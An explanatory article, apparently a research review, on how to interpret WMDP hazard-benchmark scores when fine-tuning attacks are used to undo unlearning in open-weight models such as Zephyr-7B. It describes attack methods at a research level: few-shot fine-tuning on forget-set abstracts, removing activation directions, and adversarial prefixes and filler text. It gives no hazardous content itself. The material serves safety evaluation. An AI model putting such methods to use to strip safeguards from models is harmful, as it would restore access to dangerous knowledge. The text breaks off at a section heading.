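# Recovered knowledge or relearned answer format: reading multiple-choice hazard scores after fine-tuning attacks

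## What a rising score after fine-tuning can mean

Some developers publish the weights of their language models, the billions of numbers that determine what a model writes. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it without the developer's filters and train it further. If the model learned something dangerous from its training text, the developer can't recall it after release. Unlearning is further training, done before release, that aims to make the model no longer show chosen knowledge. Researchers test it with a fine-tuning attack, which is further training of a released model to undo a safeguard. They give the model the same multiple-choice test before and after the attack, and the gain is the accuracy after minus the accuracy before. A large gain shows that the attack changed something, but several quite different changes can produce one.

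In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model. The original model answered 64.4% of the questions correctly on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge. An unlearning method called RMU lowered the score to 29.9%, where random guessing among four options would give 25%. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on five samples from the forget set (the texts whose content unlearning should suppress), and in their best result the score rose to 62.4%.

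This model's score probably rose because RMU had hidden the knowledge and five samples were enough to uncover it. The three percentages don't establish this, though, and the same pattern could mean something else with another unlearning method or another attack.

Papers from 2026 report the same pattern as the 2024 work. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) also tests Zephyr-7B, this time after an unlearning method called NPO. Three passes through the attack data raised the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy from about 26% to 51%. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that several well-known unlearning methods all failed once the attacker had tried enough learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step).

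### The test and the methods

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of over $200,000. The benchmark is called a proxy because the writers aimed at knowledge that is close to the most dangerous material or a component of it, and removed anything experts flagged as sensitive.

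The test is usually marked by letter scoring, which counts whichever of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The model never has to write a sentence, so it still gets a score even if it would refuse the question or respond with nonsense.

The biology part of WMDP is the easiest to work with. On WMDP-Cyber, Łucki and colleagues measured the original Zephyr-7B at only 42.6%, less than 18 points above guessing, compared with 39 points above in biology. They put their biology results first for this reason and call the cybersecurity results more volatile. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

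Five training methods recur in this literature.

Li and colleagues published RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) with the benchmark. RMU changes a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process text. On text from the forget set, training pushes the activations at one layer towards a fixed random vector of large magnitude, which the later layers can't use. A second term in the loss penalises any departure from the original activations on ordinary Wikipedia text.

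Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats hazardous answers as examples of what not to write and lowers their probability relative to the original model. It is gentler than the related method of gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse and tends to ruin a model quickly. Łucki and colleagues found in pilot runs that plain NPO still made the model collapse, so they added a term that preserves performance on a retain set, the texts whose content the model should still know after unlearning.

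Gradient difference (GradDiff) combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set in a single loss. The basic formula doesn't limit how far the ascent can go, so the result depends heavily on how the developer weights the two terms.

Refusal training with DPO (direct preference optimisation) is ordinary safety training, and nobody claims that it removes knowledge. The developer trains the model to prefer one of two replies to the same question, here a refusal over the correct answer. Łucki and colleagues included it for comparison. Their refusing model scored 27.9% on WMDP-Bio, lower than the RMU model, so a score near chance does not by itself show that a model has lost the knowledge.

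TAR defends against fine-tuning attacks by simulating them during training and adjusting the model's weights so that the attacks recover less. Łucki and colleagues say it can prevent some fine-tuning attacks but has no effect on others. This fits a broader criticism in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that defences built by adversarial training have each been trained against only a narrow class of attacks.

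### Six explanations of a gain

Suppose an unlearned model gets a harmless question wrong: "In which year did builders finish the Eiffel Tower: (A) 1869, (B) 1879, (C) 1889 or (D) 1899?" After a fine-tuning attack, it correctly picks C. Any of the following could explain the change.

1. Suppressed knowledge returns. The weights held the date all along, and the attack undid whatever kept the model from using it. Łucki and colleagues think this is what happened with RMU, and they have a good supporting result: by deleting one direction from the activations at each layer, with no training at all, they got the RMU model to 64.7%. They did use the original model to find those directions, but no attack data could have taught the unlearned model anything.

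2. The attack data teach the facts. Somebody puts the date into the training text and the model learns it afresh. This is a live worry with WMDP, because the biology forget set includes the very papers from which the question writers worked. The attack in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* goes further and trains on WMDP-Bio itself, minus a held-out test set. In the Zephyr case, though, teaching can't explain much. A gain of 32.5 points on 1,273 questions is about 414 more correct answers, and the attack data were five abstracts of research articles. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) has another result that is hard to square with teaching: fine-tuning on text from the cybersecurity part also restored scores in biology, and the reverse.

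3. The model relearns the answer format, the way a test wants its answer given, here a single letter. A model might still find 1889 the likeliest of the four years and have lost the habit of turning that into a C. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) gives a reason to take this seriously. Fine-tuning attacks brought accuracy back to the original level under letter scoring, but accuracy did not recover similarly when the answer was the option whose full wording the model found most probable. What the attack data look like matters here too. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on plain article text, but they attacked the NPO and DPO models with multiple-choice questions, which are also practice in the format. Those two models rose to 47.4% and 57.3%, and it would be rash to rank the three methods on these numbers alone.

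4. A letter preference disappears. A model that leans towards A whatever the question says will miss the Eiffel Tower question even if it has the date. Overall accuracy can't reveal this; the tester needs to count how often the model picks each letter. For unlearned models it is so far more a possibility to rule out than an established finding.

5. Refusal or gibberish stops. *Leak@k* (2025) gives WMDP-Bio questions a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. The standard test has no such option. It forces a letter out of a model that would mostly rather decline, and the order in which that model ranks the four letters may carry little information. An attack that gets the model answering again can then raise the score a good deal. The same goes for an attack that repairs general damage. Ataee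 and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, point out that similar forgetting scores can come from a localised change, from suppressed behaviour or from widespread collateral damage.

6. The model learns option cues. An option cue is a feature of the answer options, such as length, that points to the right one without knowledge of the subject. Suppose option C had read "1889, in time for the World's Fair in Paris". A model that has learned to pick the longest option gets this right and knows nothing about the tower. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looks for this in 28 WMDP-Cyber questions. Among the 21 where an attack raised accuracy, the correct answer was the longest option 52% of the time; among the other seven, 14%. That is eleven questions against one, and the researchers checked length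 only after a language model had looked through the results and suggested that the more detailed options tended to be right. So it is a hint and no more.

Several of these explanations can hold at once. The same few training steps might stop the gibberish, bring back the answer format and uncover the date. Restoring the format alone can't bring a model to 62.4%, because a model that has the format but no knowledge is still guessing, and guessing scores about 25%. To do better, the model needs either knowledge (old or newly taught) or a cue that points to the right option. If the attack really restored only the format, then the knowledge was in the unlearned model the whole time, and unlearning had mainly stopped the test from measuring it. A tester therefore has to work out how many points of the gain come from each source, which a single before-and-after comparison can't show.

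### Suppressed and removed knowledge

Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights, but the model does not show it when asked. Once knowledge has been removed from the weights, an attack can bring it back only by teaching it again. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the benchmark, claimed that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether". RMU has since replaced the announcement's own method, CUT.

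In the fuller paper, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the correct answer off a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance on RMU models, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than mask the information. But they also conceded that RMU perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than it unlearns it, since it changes only three layers. When they applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr-7B, and then fine-tuned on the cybersecurity forget set, the WMDP-Cyber score recovered. They had designed the method for models that users can reach only through a company's interface, where the company can apply unlearning last and attackers can't access the weights.

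Later in 2024, other groups tested the distinction directly. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned models on some of the supposedly removed facts and tested them on others that couldn't be guessed from the first set. This recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that rewording a question or adding five worked examples to the prompt could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold. A new prompt doesn't change the weights, so whatever lets the model answer a reworded question was already in them.

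Fast recovery of the score is weaker evidence than it seems that the model had the knowledge before fine-tuning. Łucki and colleagues grant that any model can relearn with enough training, and rest part of their case on how disproportionately fast the score recovers. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs mathematical examples in which a model carries no information about the relevant data and still recovers in one training step. It would be a stretch to think that Zephyr-7B recovered this way after fine-tuning on five abstracts, but the examples show that fast recovery alone doesn't prove the knowledge was already there.

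This difference matters to a developer about to release weights because it determines whether the safeguard removed anything. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) observes that filters on a model's inputs and outputs can't stop people from changing the model itself. If unlearning removed the knowledge, an attacker has to find the hazardous material elsewhere and train on it, which is a real obstacle for anyone who doesn't already have it. If unlearning only suppressed the knowledge, training on a handful of abstracts is enough to recover it. In that case, as Łucki and colleagues conclude, unlearning provides roughly the same protection as refusal training.

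A fine-tuned model can score higher without being any more useful to the attacker, for example if it has only learned to pick the longest option. Even a gain that comes from knowledge may not make the model a useful assistant. Li and colleagues say that their questions don't test whether a model will give a user the information in a helpful and timely way. Łucki and colleagues found that some adversarial prefixes, strings of text placed before a question, recovered most of the RMU model's accuracy without necessarily restoring its ability to hold a conversation. With other prefixes, the model chatted fluently but was often wrong.

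Free-text answers are a more direct check for recovered knowledge than multiple-choice scores. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) gives examples in which an unlearned model produced only uninformative replies to WMDP questions, but after relearning wrote answers that a language-model judge scored about as high as the original model's. These answers look much more like usable knowledge than a multiple-choice letter does. However, the examples were selected, and the same appendix includes others in which relearning made no difference. The judge also scored how relevant an answer was to the question, so a confident wrong answer could score well.

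## How accuracy can change while knowledge does not

A model that knows a fact must still complete several steps to answer a multiple-choice question about it correctly. In the earlier Eiffel Tower question, where options A to D are 1869, 1879, 1889 and 1899, the model must recall the date or work it out, match it to an option, connect that option to its letter, and output the letter. Unlearning can disrupt any of these steps and a fine-tuning attack can repair any of them, so the score can change a lot even when the date stored in the weights stays the same.

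### From the fact to the letter

A model that never learned the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, or has lost it, can't recall the year but can sometimes infer it. It may still know that the tower was the centrepiece of a fair for the centenary of the French Revolution, and add 100 years to 1789. The inferred answer also counts as correct on the test, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the particular fact survived unlearning.

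Matching an answer to an option is easy when the option is a bare year. If option C read "a hundred years after the storming of the Bastille", a model could know the answer is 1889 and still fail to choose C. A model can also choose an option without matching it to an answer. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that gemma-2b-it, a small open-weight model from Google, tends to choose "All of the above" on WMDP-Bio regardless of the other options, even when it comes first in the list. Such options are usually correct in that test, so this tendency raises the model's score.

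*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) introduced the term "symbol binding" for linking an option to its letter. It gives an example in which GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, fails to do this. When the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, GPT-3 gave the highest probability to A, which stood for pizza. When the order was reversed, it still gave the highest probability to A, which now stood for French beans.

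Robinson and colleagues also tested Codex, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on computer code. On OpenBookQA, a set of 500 science questions, GPT-3 got 41.4% and Codex got 83.0% with letter scoring. When the researchers hid the list of options and scored the wording of each one separately, the best results were 57.4% for GPT-3 and 65.6% for Codex. Python code contains very little science, so most of the 42-point rise under letter scoring probably came from Codex being better at matching answers to their letters. The comparison between the two methods is imperfect, because a model that sees all the options together can also weigh them against each other.

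A better way to isolate binding is to use questions where knowledge can't be the problem. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) told models that corn is yellow, then asked what colour corn is, with four colours to choose from. Every model they tested could write the colour correctly, so they could attribute wrong letters to the answer format. They also followed Olmo 7B, an open model, through its training and found that it learned the format separately from the facts. Its accuracy on this task rose from chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, even though some of its saved versions still did badly on harder tests.

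Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for these steps inside two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, by training linear probes on easy school science questions. Right after the last option, a probe could predict which option the model would choose. To test whether the probe was detecting the option or its letter, they reassigned the letters and left the options in place. The probe still identified the chosen option by its position in the list, but it failed to predict the new letter. Probes could read the letter only close to the point where the model answers.

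Wong and colleagues then edited the activations the probes had identified. Edits made right after the last option had almost no effect on the output letter, while edits at the final token (a word or piece of text) before the answer changed it strongly. So there seems to be a stage at which the model has selected an option but not yet matched it to a letter. Damage after that stage would produce wrong letters even when the model had selected the right option. This may not hold for every model, since the evidence covers two small ones and one prompt layout.

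The last step can fail when the model refuses or writes gibberish, and letter scoring hides these failures. The most probable letter can also differ from the answer the model would write out in full. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares the two and finds that models fine-tuned to follow instructions are more robust than their first-token letters suggest. Another option is to score the wording of each answer instead of its letter.

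### Letter preference in numbers

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, measured letter preference in 20 models. On 1,000 questions with the right answers spread equally over the four letters, Llama-30B answered A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, was 53.1%. With the same model and questions, moving every right answer to A raised accuracy to 68.2%, and moving every right answer to D lowered it to 41.2%.

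Zheng and colleagues treat the probability of a letter as a product of two things: how much the model favours that letter in general, and how strongly it believes in the option behind it. The sum is easier to follow in logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each possible output before it turns them into probabilities. Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding logits, so:

letter's logit = preference for the letter + belief in its option

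Suppose a test's right answers are spread equally over A to D, and a model has learned the facts needed for 60% of the questions. On those questions, the right letter's logit is 2 higher than each of the other three. On the remaining 40%, all four logits are equal. Unlearning adds 3 to A's logit on every question and changes nothing else.

For the Eiffel Tower question, the logits for A, B, C and D were 0, 0, 2 and 0, and they are now 3, 0, 2 and 0. A now has a probability of 68% and C has 25%, so the model answers A. It also answers A on every other question, whether or not it has the relevant knowledge, and scores 25%.

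A fine-tuning attack then cuts the preference for A from 3 logits to 1. The logits for the Eiffel Tower question become 1, 0, 2 and 0, making C the most likely answer at 61%. The model now correctly answers the 60% of questions for which it knows the fact. On the other 40% it still answers A, which is right a quarter of the time. Its accuracy is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70%, a gain of 45 points without learning any new facts.

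A model known never to have learned the tested facts stays at 25% throughout the attack. Apart from a preference for A, it gives the four letters equal logits on every question, so it always answers A whether that preference is 3 logits or 1. If the attack removes the preference entirely, the model guesses and still scores about 25%.

Real models don't lead by the same margin on every question. Call the share of facts the model knows *k*, and call *s* the share of those on which the right letter leads by more than the preference for A. Then:

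accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 × *k* × *s*

In the example, *k* stays at 0.6, while *s* is 0 before the attack and 1 after it. If the leads varied in size, *s* would fall gradually as the preference grew. Under the formula, unlearning can also lower accuracy to 25% without changing the model's letter preference. Suppose the model already preferred A by 1 logit, and unlearning shrinks the leads from 2 logits to 0.5. Then *s* drops to 0, although the model's belief still slightly favors the right option. Subtracting 1 logit from A would return the score to 70% with no training.

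Ordinary letter preferences are much weaker than the one in this example. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. On tests with more than two options, accuracy varied by 16.7 points on average depending on which letter held the right answer. Yet estimating each model's letter preference and dividing it out raised average accuracy by only about 0.5 points. Presumably a model gains nearly as many marks when the right answer is at its favoured letter as it loses when the answer is elsewhere.

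So a letter preference of ordinary strength can't lower accuracy by anything close to 45 points. To explain a large gain, unlearning would have to create a far stronger preference or narrow the gap between the model's top two options until an ordinary preference is enough to change its answers. Small gaps do make answers easier to change, as Ok and colleagues found that option order changes answers mainly on questions where the top two options are close.

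There is little direct evidence about letter preferences in unlearned models. In the five-option test from *Leak@k*, the NPO model declined most questions and chose D most often on the rest. D made up 2.4% of all answers, or about 31 questions, against 0.9% to 1.3% for each of the other letters. The test ranked options by their wording, so this preference may be unrelated to the letter. There is better evidence that fine-tuning can change a letter preference, since *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) proposes it as a remedy. An attack that trains on multiple-choice questions might change the preference by accident.

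### What can lift a score above chance

If each of the four letters is correct equally often, an ignorant model would score 25% whichever letter it preferred. Losing a letter preference or relearning the format therefore can't raise a score above chance on its own. Either change can only let the model use stored facts, general inference or cues in the options.

An unbalanced answer key can raise accuracy without any change in knowledge. If 30% of the right answers are at C, a model that always answers C scores 30%, and an attack that only shifts the model's preference from A to C produces a small gain. Wiegreffe and colleagues avoid this by asking every question four times, with the right answer at a different letter each time.

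A score below chance is also evidence of knowledge. Suppose the model that knows 60% of the facts answers each question it knows with the letter after the right one (A if the right answer is D) and guesses on the rest. It gets every known question wrong and scores 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%. A model that knew none of the facts would score that low only by luck, because consistently avoiding the right answer requires knowing what it is.

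Cues in the answer options are a serious problem in WMDP-Bio. According to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, the longest option is correct in 42% of the questions. A model that knew no biology and always chose the longest option would score 17 points above chance. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed the question text and showed three models only the options. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.8%. Three models guessing independently at random would all be correct on about 20 questions.

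Some of those 405 questions may still require knowledge of biology, though. A model that knows the subject may recognise the only true statement among the four options, or guess from them what the question was. The figure therefore suggests that the options give away a lot, but it may overstate how many questions could be answered without knowing any biology.

The table applies these numbers to four hypothetical models. In the last row, the model answers 30% of the questions from knowledge and chooses the longest option on the rest, which gives an accuracy of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.42 ≈ 59%.

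| Model and effect of the attack | Facts known throughout | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for A falls from 3 logits to 1 | 60% | 25% | 70% | 45 points |
| The same change in an ignorant model | None | 25% | 25% | 0 points |
| An ignorant model learns to choose the longest option | None | 25% | 42% | 17 points |
| The preference stops hiding facts and the model learns to choose the longest option | 30% | 25% | 59% | 34 points |

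The confound can therefore make the score before the attack understate the model's knowledge, or make the score after the attack overstate it. The model in the first row had the knowledge all along, so a developer who trusted the 25% would have released it by mistake. The model in the third row still lacks the knowledge after the attack, so a tester who trusted the 42% would wrongly conclude that unlearning had failed.

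The last row combines both errors. Its gain is about as large as the one Łucki and colleagues measured for RMU, even though the model has only 30% of the facts. Without the option cue, the model would have reached 47.5% accuracy. To separate the two parts, testers need to measure a baseline by running the same attack on a model that lacks the facts.

### Valid letters and right answers after unlearning

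Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, checked how often unlearned models output a letter. They gave WMDP-Bio to the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B, without any fine-tuning attack, and counted an output as valid if the model's most probable next token was exactly A, B, C or D. Only 36.9% of outputs were valid. When they letter-scored all the questions, accuracy was 38.9% on those with valid outputs and 25.2% on the rest.

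On 1,273 questions, that is about 183 right out of the 470 with a valid letter, and 202 right out of the 803 without one. The difference is too large to be luck. Nearly all of the RMU model's small advantage over guessing comes from the 470 questions on which it gave a valid letter.

This looks like a format problem, and Jang and colleagues take it as evidence that unlearning mainly suppresses knowledge at the output. But in the same paper they also argue the opposite, that the models aren't hiding knowledge through their formatting, because accuracy from the written outputs agrees closely with accuracy from the letter probabilities.

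The split can't show whether missing letters caused the errors, because the questions were not randomly assigned to the two groups. RMU disturbs the model's activations on text that resembles the forget set, and a stronger disturbance may make the model more likely to lose both the answer and the letter. That would produce the same numbers even if the missing letters caused no errors. The same RMU model gave a valid letter on 95% of a set of 100 general questions, which supports this reading because it shows that the model can still use the format and mostly loses it on the subject it was trained to forget. The 470 questions might also be easier. Scoring the original model separately on both groups would test that.

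Letter scoring also removes the simplest format problem, in which the model has the right answer but a refusal gets in the way. If that were the only problem, the right letter should still have scored above the other three more often than chance, but on those 803 questions it didn't. This doesn't prove the knowledge was gone, because a model that isn't about to write a letter may never have linked its chosen option to one, and then the four letter probabilities would not reflect the choice.

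Even on a generous estimate, format explains only a modest part of the RMU model's lost accuracy. If restoring valid letters raised accuracy across all 1,273 questions to 38.9%, the overall score would rise by less than 9 points from 30.2%. The original Zephyr-7B scored 66.5% in the same study, so most of the loss would remain, including on questions where the RMU model gave a valid letter.

Changing the prompt also changed the share of valid letters but had little effect on accuracy. When Jang and colleagues rewrote the questions as conversations, the valid share fell to 22.7% and letter-scored accuracy was 28.9%. In one of two runs with the questions in Hindi, the valid share rose to 51.6% and accuracy was 30.1%. These results count against the format explanation but don't rule it out, because translation may make the questions harder, which could cancel out a benefit from better formatting.

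In the same analysis, a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with another method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), gave a valid letter 94.0% of the time. It was 30.4% accurate when it gave a valid letter and 27.1% accurate when it did not. Only about 76 questions lacked a valid letter, too few to draw a conclusion from the 3-point difference.

The ELM figures may also be wrong. All but one are identical to the figures for the questions translated into Vietnamese. The exception is the accuracy when invalid outputs count as mistakes, which is 18.3%. That is inconsistent with the other ELM figures, because if 94.0% of outputs were valid and 30.5% of those were right, the accuracy would be about 29%. Most likely someone copied the Vietnamese results into the ELM row. If the 18.3% is correct and about 30% of the valid outputs were right, then closer to 60% of outputs were valid. The overall letter-scored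 accuracy of about 30% is more reliable, because a separate table in the paper gives the same value.

ELM is still a good example of a score that understated knowledge. When Jang and colleagues put unrelated Hindi filler text before each question, the ELM model's letter-scored accuracy rose from 30% to 57.1%. The filler contained no biology, so the model must already have had whatever it used to answer. Missing letters can't explain the 30% either, since both scores were letter-scored. The same filler left the RMU model at 30.7%.

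## Score the same answers in several ways

The easiest way to check a gain is to score the original model, the unlearned model, and the unlearned model after the fine-tuning attack on the same questions in several ways. This needs no further training. Accuracy should rise under every scoring method if the attack recovered knowledge, but only under methods that depend on answer letters if it just restored the model's ability to give a letter.

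Developers rarely score answers about hazardous knowledge in several ways. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists how earlier work tested twelve unlearning methods. Seven of them had results for forgetting on WMDP, all from multiple-choice questions only. After adding open answers, Fan and colleagues concluded that multiple-choice accuracy often makes unlearning look more successful than it is.

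### Four ways to score an answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues write letter scoring as a formula in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*:

answer = the letter ℓ among A, B, C and D with the highest Pr(ℓ | *p*)

Here *p* is the whole prompt: the question, the options and the word "Answer:". Letter scoring rules out gains that come merely from the model printing a letter where it used to refuse, but a gain can still come from a weaker preference for particular letters or from the model getting better at linking options to letters.

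Text scoring compares the wording of the options:

answer = the option *a* with the highest (1/|*a*|) × log Pr(*a* | *q*)

This time *q* is the question alone and |*a*| is the number of tokens in the option. The log probability of an option is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Every extra token lowers that sum, so the formula divides by |*a*|. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which "moves" is one token and "stays still" is three, so a plain sum favours "moves" just because it is shorter.

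Suppose the question is "When was the Eiffel Tower completed?" The option "1887" is one token with a log probability of −3, and "March 1889" is two tokens with a total log probability of −4. If we score by the total, the top answer is "1887". If we normalise for length by averaging over tokens, the scores are −3 and −2, and the top answer is "March 1889".

Text scoring doesn't use the answer letters, so a gain in the text score can't come directly from the model relearning the letter format or losing a preference for certain letters.

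The formula also leaves the list of options out of the prompt, which makes it a cloze test, where the model completes an answer without seeing the choices. A tester could instead list the options and then score their wording, but the model can then still compare them and favour the longest, or "All of the above". A cloze test rules out cues that depend on comparing the options. Other cues remain, because some phrases are more likely than others whatever the question, and dividing by length may favour long options, whose last few tokens are often easy to predict.

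Going straight from letter scoring to a cloze test therefore changes two things at once. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses a more careful three-step design. It scores the wording of the options without letters beside them, then the wording with letters, and then the letters alone. Comparing the first two steps isolates the effect of displaying letters. Comparing the last two still mixes in other differences, because a letter and a phrase differ in length and in how they split into tokens.

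The fourth way is to let the model write an answer and have a person or another model grade it. If the prompt contains no options, this rules out answer format, letter preference and option cues as explanations for the score. It is also closest to what an attacker would do with the model. However, refusals and gibberish count as wrong answers, so the score may rise only because the model has stopped producing them.

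That drawback can be large even when the model only has to write a letter. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored 30.2% on WMDP-Bio when Jang and colleagues used letter scoring, but 14.3% when they marked what the model wrote. If an attack made this model write its most probable letter every time and changed nothing else, its written score would rise by about 16 points and its letter score wouldn't change.

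None of the four separates knowledge the model had before the attack from facts it learned from the attack data. A model that has just learned the date of the Eiffel Tower will score higher in every format.

### Letter scores that recover and text scores that lag

Feng and colleagues applied both formulas to WMDP-Bio after fine-tuning two unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B, one made with RMU and one with NPO, on up to 50 samples. As noted earlier, letter scores returned to about the original level but text scores did not. The text score lagged most clearly for NPO. Their paper shows these results only as curves, without stating the values.

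A relearned answer format can't lift accuracy above chance by itself, so the results don't show that the attack merely taught the models to give letters again. If the models had kept the knowledge and only lost the ability to give the right letter, text scoring would have revealed that knowledge before the attack, since it doesn't need the letter. Feng and colleagues describe text accuracy as failing to recover, so it was presumably low before the attack too.

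The score before the attack therefore matters as much as the gain. Imagine an original model that scores 64% by letter and 45% by text. Three unlearned versions of it could all show the same gain by letter:

| Letter score, before and after | Text score, before and after | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|
| 27%, then 62% | 44%, then 45% | The model had the knowledge throughout, and the attack repaired the route to the letter |
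| 27%, then 62% | 26%, then 43% | The knowledge came back, or the attack data taught it |
| 27%, then 62% | 26%, then 30% | Unclear: option cues, or knowledge that the text score doesn't register |

The NPO result looks most like the last row. The text score may miss knowledge here because NPO training lowers the probability of hazardous answers, and text scoring measures much the same kind of probability. An NPO model might pick the right option from a list and still give its wording a low probability. RMU doesn't target the probability of particular words, which would fit its smaller shortfall.

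The unlearning data may matter as well as the method. In a related experiment in the same paper, Feng and colleagues used an NPO model that had unlearned from multiple-choice questions and an RMU model that had unlearned from article text. If they used the same two models here, we can't tell whether NPO itself or the question format produced the larger gap.

Placing an optimised string of text before each question produced a similar contrast, bringing the RMU model to 53.9% when scored by letter but only 26.3% when scored by generated answer.

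Another experiment in the same paper shows how much the choice of score can change the assessment of a method. For each of the first 100 WMDP-Bio questions, the experiment searched for a short text that made the right answer rank first when added to the prompt. When the right letter only had to outrank the other three, the search succeeded on 98% of questions for the original model, 93% for RMU and 86% for NPO. When the letter had to outrank every other token in the model's vocabulary, the figures were 90%, 42% and 47%. When the model had to write out the right answer, they were 31%, 25% and 43%.

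By the first measure unlearning did very little, by the second it worked fairly well, and by the third NPO made things worse. The first deserves the least trust, because the original model gets only 64.4% of WMDP-Bio right by letter without help. A search that reaches 98% must often be finding text that pushes the model towards the right letter whether or not it knows the answer. The third is also doubtful, because a difference of 12 points between two models on 100 questions could easily be luck.

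### Questions that the options give away

A cloze test deals with cues by hiding the options. A tester can also keep the options and drop the questions on which cues help most. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did both in *Deep Ignorance*. They had trained language models from scratch on text from which they had filtered hazardous biology, and they wanted to know how much these models still knew. WMDP-Bio in its original form was a poor guide, because always choosing the longest option scored 46% in their count. (The figure of 42% given earlier comes from a different study, which may have measured length or handled ties differently.)

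The first subset, WMDP-Bio Robust MCQA, contains the 868 questions left after removing the 405 mentioned earlier, which three models all answered correctly from the options alone. Without seeing the questions, Llama 3.3 70B answered 54.7% of the full set correctly, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 was included because its training data reportedly end in December 2023, three months before WMDP's release, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

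Going by their percentages, Llama 3.3 chose correctly on about 696 of the 1,273 questions. Removing 405 of those leaves about 291 correct out of 868, or 33.5%. The same calculation gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2, so these three models could gain little from the options in the remaining questions. A fine-tuning attack might still teach a model cues that these three didn't use.

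The table compares the model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on unfiltered text with one of their filtered models.

| Questions | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 41.2% | 11.6 points |
| The 405 dropped | 73.3% | 56.8% | 16.5 points |
| The 868 kept | 43.2% | 33.9% | 9.3 points |

The filtered model should know little hazardous biology, yet it got more than half of the 405 dropped questions right. Cues probably explain much of that, with some help from general biology. But filtering made a bigger difference on the dropped questions than on the kept questions, and it would have made no difference on them if cues explained everything. The dropped questions therefore also measure knowledge, and some of that measurement is lost without them. If an unlearned model's gain shrinks on the robust subset, it would be wrong to attribute the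 whole reduction to cues.

The second subset, WMDP-Bio Verified Cloze, is for testing models without showing them the answer options. Some questions make no sense without the options, such as those that ask which of the following is best or include "All of the above". O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find these questions, removed 197 and kept 1,076. They then gave the model being tested each question alone and took the option with the highest length-normalised log probability as its answer. A harmless example would be to ask in which year builders finished the Eiffel Tower and score "1869", "1879", "1889" and "1899" separately.

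On the cloze test, the unfiltered model scored only 36.3%, and the filtered models scored at about chance. The gap of about 11 points was much the same as on the full multiple-choice test, so the cloze test distinguished a model that has the knowledge from one that lacks it about as well, despite the lower scores. The filtered models' result is also easier to interpret because there is little above-chance accuracy to explain.

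One attack in the study, which changed a model's activations instead of its weights, raised scores when the options were visible but not in the cloze test. The researchers tuned it on 32 held-out questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the filtered models had picked up general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which would mean that such a gain could come from cues. That seems likely, since 32 questions can't teach much biology and the models had little hidden knowledge to uncover. Feng and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning raised accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions about fictitious authors.

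Cues are a less convincing explanation for the NPO result, in which the letter score returned to about the original model's 64%. Choosing the longest option gets 46%, and the best of three much larger models got 54.7% from the options alone. To reach 64% from cues alone, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on at most 50 samples would have to exploit them better than a 70-billion-parameter model. Some of its right answers probably came from knowledge, either old or newly taught, that the text score didn't detect.

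### Why a missing gain in text proves little

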